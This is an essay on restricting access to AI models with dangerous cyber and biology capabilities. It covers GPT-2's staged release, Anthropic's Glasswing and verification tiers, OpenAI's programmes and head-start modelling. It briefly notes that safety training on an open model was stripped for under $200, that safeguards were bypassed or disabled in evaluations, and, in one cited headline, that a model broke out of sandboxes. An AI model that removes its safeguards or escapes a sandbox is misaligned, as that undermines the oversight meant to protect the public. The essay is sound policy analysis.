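# Diffusion and concentration of dangerous AI capabilities: making early access to powerful models accountable

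## What is at issue when a powerful AI model is given to some people and not to others?

Restricted access means releasing an artificial intelligence model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to users approved by a government or by the model's developer, the company that trains it and controls its release. Access is usually restricted because the model has a dangerous capability, an ability that could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by finding and exploiting flaws in software or by helping to make a biological weapon. The practice drew wide attention in 2026, when the American developer Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected defenders of software under Project Glasswing. Restricting access involves a trade-off between diffusion, the spread of a capability to many independent users, and concentration, in which only a few holders can use it.

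The difficulty starts with dual use, which means that the same ability serves both protection and attack, often through the same steps. Suppose a hospital runs a program that opens image files without checking their length. A file that is too long spills into a part of memory where the computer keeps its instructions, and whoever wrote the file can then run commands on the hospital's machine. A model that searches the program's code for such mistakes will show where the check is missing and what sort of file triggers the fault. The programmer who maintains the software needs this information to add the check and test the repair, and an intruder needs it to build the file. Both make the same request up to this point, so a filter that refuses it blocks both the repair and the attack.

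In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a user either knows too little to use a technology at all or knows enough to use it for any purpose, good or harmful. He also described a further level of dual use, in which people can modify a system designed only for beneficial purposes so that it serves harmful ones. A developer that cannot tell a defender from an attacker from the request alone may instead consider who is making it.

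### From internal use to open weights

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an application programming interface (API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers), downloadable, and fully open. Most of these levels describe a technical channel, and Solaiman treated the selection of users, which she called gating, as a separate choice that a developer can add to a hosted, API or downloadable release. The disputes of 2026 are mainly about who is selected. The options range from internal use to open weights, where the developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and change it.

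| Release option | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Can the developer reverse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer's staff; outsiders may not know that the model exists | Nothing has left the company |
| Named partners | Organisations that the developer picks | Partners, as deeply as their agreement allows | Yes, unless a partner holds a copy |
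| Verified users | Applicants who meet the access criteria | Those users, mostly by putting questions to the model | Yes, account by account |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone who accepts the terms | Anyone, from the outside only | Yes, for future use |
| Open weights | Anyone with strong enough hardware | Anyone, down to the parameters, though the training data may stay private | No |

A developer can withdraw access abruptly when the model runs on its own servers. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals. Louise Marie Hurel describes the episode in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. But withdrawing access only stops future requests, so a user who has already saved a description of a software flaw still has it.

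Restricting a model to selected users works less well once they have copies of it. Solaiman observed that approved users can share passwords or screens, or send the weights to someone else, and no developer can watch them all. Stability AI planned in 2022 to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release. Solaiman still considered gated access a useful barrier, though she cautioned that the organisation controlling access makes decisions that concentrate power.

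Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or limit how people use downloaded copies, withdraw those copies or repair their safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an openly available model, for less than $200 of computing. But outsiders can scrutinize a model better when its developer gives up more control. Researchers who have the weights can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, whereas those who can only type questions into a hosted model see just its answers.

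### GPT-2 and staged release

The precedent for withholding a language model on safety grounds is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs from an opening line. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would release a much smaller version but withhold the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people could use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce the model and acknowledged that it was not sure the decision was right, but it hoped to give the field time to discuss such releases.

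By May OpenAI had turned the decision into a method called staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models one after another, from weaker to stronger. OpenAI wrote in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses between releases leave time to analyse risks and benefits. It released a version with about 350 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. It gave selected partners in AI and security early access to the larger versions.

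The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised how it did so, warning that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media as a source of truth.

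Then two master's students at Brown University built the model themselves. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, August 2019) reported that the students had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted another group's code, reassembled the training text from links that Reddit users had shared, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing supplied by Google. Their model predicted most test texts about as well as OpenAI's did. They published the weights, arguing that others could also reproduce the model and that large language models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put downloads of the students' dataset at close to 500,000 a month.

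When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a study by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so the last increase in size seemed to add little credibility. But partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector recognised only about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

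The months of preparation may have kept misuse down, or a text generator of that quality may never have been very dangerous. The second explanation seems likelier, since a model of the same size had been free to download since August. But OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats, and a few months with little sign of misuse are weak evidence for either explanation. The episode gives firmer evidence about how long a developer's lead lasts. OpenAI planned its stages over nine months, and outsiders matched the full model after about six. Outsiders should take longer to match a model that costs far more to train, which matters for any plan to give defenders a head start.

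In August 2019 OpenAI called staged release combined with partner sharing a likely "key foundation of responsible publication". Solaiman, who charted releases from 2018 to 2022, found that closed and limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful models from large companies tended to be closed. She noted that caution about risk could explain this pattern, but the chart also shows how many large companies had become able to build such models and keep them closed.

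Jack Clark, one of the people behind the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, has since grown warier of acting on forecasts of harm. In a passage that Willison (2024) excerpted, he cautions against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He stands by a more modest recommendation from the GPT-2 work, that governments monitor AI's effects and diffusion more systematically.

### Structured access

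A developer that uses staged release cannot recall anything it has published. Shevlane proposed an alternative called structured access, which lets people use a model without handing it over to them. The developer sets one group of controls on who may use the model and for what, and another to prevent users from getting around those rules by modifying or copying the model. Both are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers.

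Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI sorted uses into three classes: extracting keywords was generally acceptable, spam was forbidden, and writing social media posts required case-by-case review. OpenAI could also monitor how customers used the model and block those who broke the rules. Shevlane acknowledged that the arrangement had commercial motives as well as safety ones.

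GPT-2 did not meet his definition. He classed it as selective disclosure, because the smaller versions were also worse at harmless writing and anyone could modify them. Selective disclosure can be poorly suited to its purpose, as it was with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot therefore produced no text at all unless a user found substitute code online, which made it fully functional.

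Developers have since used hosted access to make finer distinctions between users. By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI ran separate tiers for cybersecurity specialists, according to RUSI's commentary. Shevlane had foreseen the main objection, that such arrangements centralise power in developers, who may choose badly, have services to sell, and may not have to account for their choices. He replied that governments or independent civil bodies could set the standards, or that a shared platform could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets access to which models. He also doubted that publishing a model distributes power in the relevant sense, because it gives people the freedom to use the model without giving them a say in how others use it, and makes collective rules harder to enforce.

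That is a good argument for institutions, but a weaker defence of structured access without them. In 2026, RUSI found that access standards were still fragmented and that companies were setting them ad hoc for different groups.

### Responsible deployment and accountability

Developers tend to call their handling of these choices responsible deployment. The phrase usually covers testing for dangerous capabilities before release, building in safeguards, admitting users in stages, watching for misuse, and keeping the ability to withdraw access. When Solaiman surveyed the field in 2023, no standards body had settled what responsible release requires. Critics of the phrase object that unaccountable developers are making a decision that affects everyone.

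Companies answer to shareholders, customers and courts about many things, so that claim goes too far if taken literally. The narrower and more serious charge is that nobody outside a company can demand reasons for its access decisions and act on the reply.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers a way to test this charge. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a veto or a ruined reputation, and a different body may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Consequences need not follow in every case, but Bovens argues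 that unless they are possible, the actor is merely supplying information.

Suppose a small security firm applies for access to a restricted model and the developer refuses. If the developer has published its access criteria, it has been transparent, which helps any forum that exists but does not create one. If it also consulted security firms before writing the criteria, Bovens classes that as participation, because it contributes to a decision beforehand and involves no judgement of it afterwards. Even a letter explaining the refusal does not make the developer accountable if it can ignore the firm's reply. The developer becomes accountable when it must explain the refusal to a forum that can question it, find the refusal unjustified, and have it corrected or impose a penalty.

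Bovens wrote about public institutions, particularly those of the European Union. Applying his test to a company stretches it, because a private business may ordinarily choose its customers. The stretch is defensible here because access to a dangerous capability also affects the safety of people who have no dealings with the developer, such as the patients of the hospital with the faulty program. Public authorities routinely make such decisions, and people expect them to justify them.

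### Whether to restrict, whom to admit, who decides

People arguing about restricted models often confuse three questions: whether to restrict a model at all, who should get access if it is restricted, and who makes those decisions. A developer that shows its model can break into banks has given a reason to restrict it, but has not shown that it chose the right partners or that it should be the one choosing. Likewise, an applicant who proves that the list of partners favours the developer's business friends has not made a case for publishing the weights.

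Whether to restrict access to a model depends largely on evidence about its marginal risk (the harm its release would add beyond what existing tools already make possible) and on what people without access would lose. If access is restricted, who should get it depends on what it is for. RUSI's commentary distinguishes governments that want to examine a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who use it to repair their own systems. A group chosen to repair their own systems may include nobody able or willing to publish a critical evaluation.

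Toh and Jain compare three options for who decides a model's access tier. Developers can assign the tiers themselves, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which has more authority but is slower and less precise. Toh and Jain prefer a third option, in which an independent body certifies the tiers against published evaluations. They support this preference with argument and report no trial of it. Any outside body also brings dangers, including regulatory capture, in which public rules are bent toward the interests of the firms they govern.

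*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed an earlier, more limited version of the idea, in which a neutral "staged release board" would choose who receives a model early. This was partly meant to keep audits honest. If the developer can revoke auditors' access, they may fear losing it for publishing unflattering results. Who chooses the recipients can therefore affect the evidence on whether the model needed restricting at all.

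## How do developers choose who gets a restricted model?

Anthropic itself chose most of the first users of Mythos in April 2026. By October it had set up an application process with written requirements, so it has used two quite different ways of selecting users for much the same capability.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had not released to the public. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a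 separate programme. The announcement offered other companies no way to apply and did not explain how Anthropic chose among candidates.

Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and do penetration testing, in which authorised testers attack a system to learn how an intruder would get in. Usage credits covered the early work. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

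The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He found the risk credible, partly because maintainers of Linux and of the data-transfer tool curl had begun to receive many accurate bug reports made with AI, but he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a great way to build buzz. He gives evidence about whether to restrict the model, not about who should get access, though he did want OpenAI to join the partners.

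Confidentiality agreements initially limited what partners could tell outsiders. In May, Anthropic began letting them share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Journal that partners had originally asked for the agreements and that the company had adapted them as the programme matured. Around the same time Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US representative, objected in a letter that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Secrecy makes sense for the details of an unrepaired flaw, but not for general lessons about finding and repairing flaws, which organisations outside the programme could have used straight away.

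On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and that Anthropic worked on the expansion with the US government, existing partners and others. The new members included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it reached the figure.

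That yardstick favours software suppliers over the organisations that use their products. When access is scarce, it makes sense to give it to those whose fixes protect the most people. A regional hospital would fall far short of 100 million people, but it would benefit if the maker of its records system were a partner and sent out fixes. The hospital still could not use the model on programs its own staff had written, and no vendor would do that for it. When Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

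### One model in two versions

A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it first to members of Glasswing. The company also planned a version for selected biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

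Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and kept all traffic on both for 30 days to check for misuse. It has kept the prices equal since. Version 5.2 of each model, released on 9 November, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That is 68% less than Mythos Preview cost. Verified organisations therefore pay no more per token for a model with fewer safeguards.

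As the classifiers have improved, the public version has blocked fewer requests. Anthropic acknowledged in June that Fable 5 would sometimes block harmless requests, but said this affected under 5% of sessions. From September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone could use Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits, the working code that turns a flaw into an attack. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Each time Anthropic narrows the safeguards, some people no longer need verification.

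Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos indirectly, through Claude Security, without joining the verification programme. Claude Security, which has run on Mythos since August, scans a customer's code, lists the flaws with severity ratings and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and patches cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This is a sensible way to separate repair from attack, though it works best if customers scan only code they own. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

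### Applying for Mythos

On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with an older program under which its less capable models had blocked fewer requests from vetted security teams. The combined program, announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three tiers. All of them include Mythos, but with different safeguards.

Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and confirming suspected flaws. It is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit writing, for up to 75 people in an approved organisation. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to test critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks.

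The company's guide for applicants, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, describes the procedure as it stood in early December with Mythos 5.2:

1. The applicant opens a paid account and registers as an individual or a business. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Whoever applies for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.
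2. The applicant describes its security work. An organisation must also attest that it has certain protections in place. For Defense Access these are multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and the replacement of API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic.
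3. Red Team applicants supply evidence of their competence. A security firm needs one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for a year, advertises testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.
4. Anthropic decides, aiming to take two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand was making Red Team reviews slower. It reviews every Specialized application together with the US government and sets no target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.
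5. On most business accounts, an administrator then assigns the access to particular staff. The organisation needs separate approval before it uses Mythos to serve customers, and Anthropic was not yet accepting products that would let those customers give the model their own instructions.

A small security firm can now find out what it must prove to get access, which it could not have learned from the Glasswing announcement. If Anthropic turns the firm down, it can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the guide describes no appeal. Approved users can use a form to report requests that the safeguards blocked by mistake, according to an email Anthropic (2026) sent to a customer in September. Anthropic reviews these reports itself, and the form does not help organisations that it has denied access altogether.

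The tier an applicant gets greatly affects what they can do with the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, running each one five times at each level of access. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The exercises resembled attacks, so the results understate how much Defense Access helps with ordinary defensive work. But they do mean that an independent researcher, however skilled, cannot use the model for most of what a testing firm can do with it.

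An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons why an organisation might not get access. The organisation's main business might fall outside defence, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm its identity. Anthropic considered the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on or use it for something else. By December, the guide's advice to refused applicants no longer included this list.

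The caution about military customers is hard to reconcile with Glasswing's membership, which Tech Brew reported included the Pentagon. Anthropic's published factors do not explain why it treated a defence ministry differently from a contractor, though it may have had good reasons. Glasswing members also moved into Specialized Access without reapproval for the models they already used. The organisations with the fewest restrictions therefore include many that Anthropic selected before it published detailed criteria.

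Biologists apply separately, through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, had enrolled the first participants by 1 September, and was inviting other life scientists to apply by November. Successful applicants get a Mythos model with biology safeguards suited to professional research and its other safeguards unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they pay the same price and have the same 30-day retention period as security teams. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a hospital that wants help with both network security and drug research would have to apply twice.

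### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also divides its biology users into levels. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its mainline models for legitimate biological work and directs those that need its most capable biology models to a separate product, GPT-Rosalind. An applicant for the mainline models must prove its identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may ask for more documents before or after approval.

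An approved institution then takes on much of the supervision. It agrees to maintain channels for reporting misconduct, review who has access, and name someone to watch for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. If its access is used in a way that breaks the terms, it must cover any resulting third-party claims, unless it is a government body that cannot lawfully agree to this. OpenAI can suspend an institution at its sole discretion, without a refund. These terms give a university a strong reason to supervise its researchers, but a small laboratory with no compliance staff may struggle to accept them.

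Another OpenAI scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. The Trusted Access form is more open in this respect, since applicants don't need an OpenAI account.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI has likewise paired a public model with less restricted access for selected users. According to its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to expand access with less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on the cyber test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but each company ran the test on different tasks, so the scores do not show which model is stronger. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, as Business Today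 reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

The table compares Glasswing with the two application programmes whose terms appear above in most detail.

| | Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, with Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Broad: importance of the software and, from June, unspecified security requirements | Detailed, with more evidence required for higher tiers | Identity, affiliation, suitable research purpose and internal controls |
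| Who judges | Anthropic, which worked with the US government on the June expansion | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |
| Identity checks | Not published | Photo ID, possibly a selfie; registration details for organisations | Required; method not stated in the terms |
| Price per million input and output tokens | $25 and $125, after free credits; $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 | $8 and $40 | Not stated in the terms |
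| Logging | 30 days for Mythos 5; not published for Mythos Preview | 30 days by default, with some exemptions | Institution monitors its own users; OpenAI's logging not stated in the terms |
| Public list of recipients | Eleven launch partners; the rest not published | Not published | Not stated in the terms |
| Reasons for refusal | Not published | General factors listed in October | Not stated in the terms |
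| Appeal | Not published | Not published; applicants may reapply after seven days | Not stated in the terms |
| End date | None announced; merged into the next programme in October | Not published | Not stated in the terms |

Anthropic's criteria became much more precise between April and December, which lets applicants prepare better evidence. But the rows on recipients and appeals changed very little, so outsiders still cannot check whether Anthropic applies its criteria evenly.

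### Who got in

The named launch partners are mostly very large technology companies, plus a bank and a non-profit foundation. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) described the first 50 or so members as mostly American companies. The June expansion added more countries and sectors, but the newer Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations when it was released on 1 September. Anthropic said then that it was working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

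Specialist security companies entered through the verification programme. Salivio (2026), in *MIND first data security firm in Anthropic cyber scheme*, reported in May that MIND was the first data security provider to join. At the time, the programme offered fewer blocks on Anthropic's other models but did not include Mythos. Patrick Münch announced his company's acceptance in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, and Cymulate, which tests companies' defences, published a similar notice. These companies sell security services, so they have a reason to advertise their approval. A hospital or a water company has less to gain from announcing it and might prefer that attackers not know, so voluntary announcements are a poor guide to the membership as a whole.

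Several recipients also do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. These ties do not prove favouritism, because the three companies run so much of the world's software that almost any list of important defenders would include them. The choice of less prominent members would be a better test. If Anthropic admitted its business partners more often than other organisations of similar importance, the ties probably mattered. Checking this would require the names of the other members and a record of whom Anthropic turned down.

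## Does giving defenders a head start make everyone safer?

Anthropic's ties to its early partners would matter less if their access also protected outsiders, such as the regional hospital that relies on its suppliers for fixes. The case for restricted access therefore leans on the head start, the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' access to an equivalent. The argument needs five premises:

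1. The capability gives attackers real help.
2. Attackers will get an equivalent, but only later.
3. Defenders can use the interval to repair many of the flaws.
4. The restriction holds for that long.
5. The repairs reach people outside the programme.

If attackers gain little from the model, restricting it mainly inconveniences defenders. And the programme protects only its partners if the repairs stay within their own systems. The evidence from 2026 supports the claims about attackers better than the claims about repair.

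### Differential access and adaptation buffers

Differential access means shaping who can use a model's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It can take three forms, depending on how dangerous the model is. A developer promotes access to a low-risk model, perhaps by publishing its weights or paying organisations to adopt it. It manages access to a riskier one by checking identities, monitoring use and giving priority to defenders whose work protects others. It denies access to the most dangerous models by default but still admits a few defenders under strict security, so even this form differs from simply withholding the model.

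The developer chooses defenders by asking how many people depend on an organisation and how securely it could handle the model. These criteria can conflict. A rural water company, for example, may be vital to its region but have nobody able to run the model safely. The developer or a government could then keep the model to itself and use it to test the company's defences. Glasswing came close to denial by default, while Anthropic's later verification programme is a form of managed access.

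In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner called the gap between the best models and those that anyone can obtain an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Training the best model gets more expensive over time, but reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper, and she reckoned that a laptop with a good gaming chip can often do within a couple of years what once took a world-class computing cluster. She argued that a permanent ban on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, would therefore have to cover more and more people, becoming more invasive and less effective.

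Toner therefore favours keeping delays short and using them urgently. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, encourage companies to build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer, because defenders could start work before the dangerous model exists. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

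*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already sorted what a society can do with such time. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone misuses it, the misuse succeeds, and wider damage follows. Restricting access targets the spread. Adaptation takes the spread as given and targets the later steps, by making misuse harder or less worthwhile, stopping attempts from succeeding, and limiting the damage afterwards. For the hospital, this could mean cross-border policing that makes punishment credible, a repaired image program, and spare systems that keep the wards running during an attack. Only the repair requires someone to find the flaw first, so defenders who spend their whole head start finding flaws neglect much of what could protect the hospital.

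### How much would attackers gain?

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a simulated network for a fictional research company, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers, and did not plant a route through the defences. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's Windows systems, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

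AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in a router made the protected systems easier to reach than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. These caveats matter more for a bank with a security team on duty all night than for a small hospital without one. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might steer them past the points where they get stuck.

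In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic reported in May that the browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. That is a large improvement on Anthropic's older model, but it doesn't show how Mythos compares with rival models. If Schneier is right and rival models are just as good, such models are still as useful to attackers, but restricting Mythos gives defenders less extra time to prepare.

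In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. The number could be low because the other flaws were of little use to attackers, or because the head start worked and the flaws were repaired before attackers could use them. We therefore can't tell from this count how dangerous the capability is.

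### How soon do attackers catch up?

Older models show the falling cost that Toner described. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

The usual measure of attackers' access is the best open-weight model, since anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

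AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks on networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

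AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. Results from the next open model it tested suggest that this could take longer. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but stayed far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Barry's later estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is also at the upper end of AISI's range. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between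 December 2026 and June 2027.

Some attackers don't have to wait for open weights. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 became available to OpenAI's customers on 23 April, sixteen days after Glasswing began. OpenAI could still refuse requests and close accounts, but an attacker who could get around these controls had a comparable model within weeks. A state might also steal a model or train its own. The head start is therefore shorter against the most capable attackers than against criminals who depend on free models.

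### Illustration: how much can defenders repair in time?

Suppose defenders have a head start of H days and repair half of the remaining known flaws every m days. Half of the flaws are left after m days, a quarter after 2m days, and 2^(−H/m) of them after H days. By the end of the head start, defenders have repaired a share of 1 − 2^(−H/m).

| Head start (H) | Time to repair half of what remains (m) | Share repaired when attackers catch up |
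|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 60 days | 75% |
| 120 days | 240 days | 29% |
| 240 days | 240 days | 50% |
| 120 days | 120 days | 50% |

A head start of 120 days, about the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured, lets defenders fix three quarters of the flaws if repair is quick and fewer than a third if it is slow. Only the ratio of the head start H to the repair time m matters, so doubling the speed of repair helps as much as doubling the head start. Faster repair is also the better option where there is a choice, because a developer lengthens a head start by keeping people out and has no control over its rivals' releases.

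The formula is too favorable to defenders in one respect. It assumes they know about all the flaws on the first day, but in practice they keep finding more.

### What Glasswing found and repaired

According to Anthropic, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed or repaired.

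The evidence on companies fixing their own code is fairly encouraging. Mozilla had fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws. Customers of Claude Security, which then ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are the companies' own figures, but the speed is plausible because a firm that owns its code can assign staff to fix it and doesn't need anyone else's permission.

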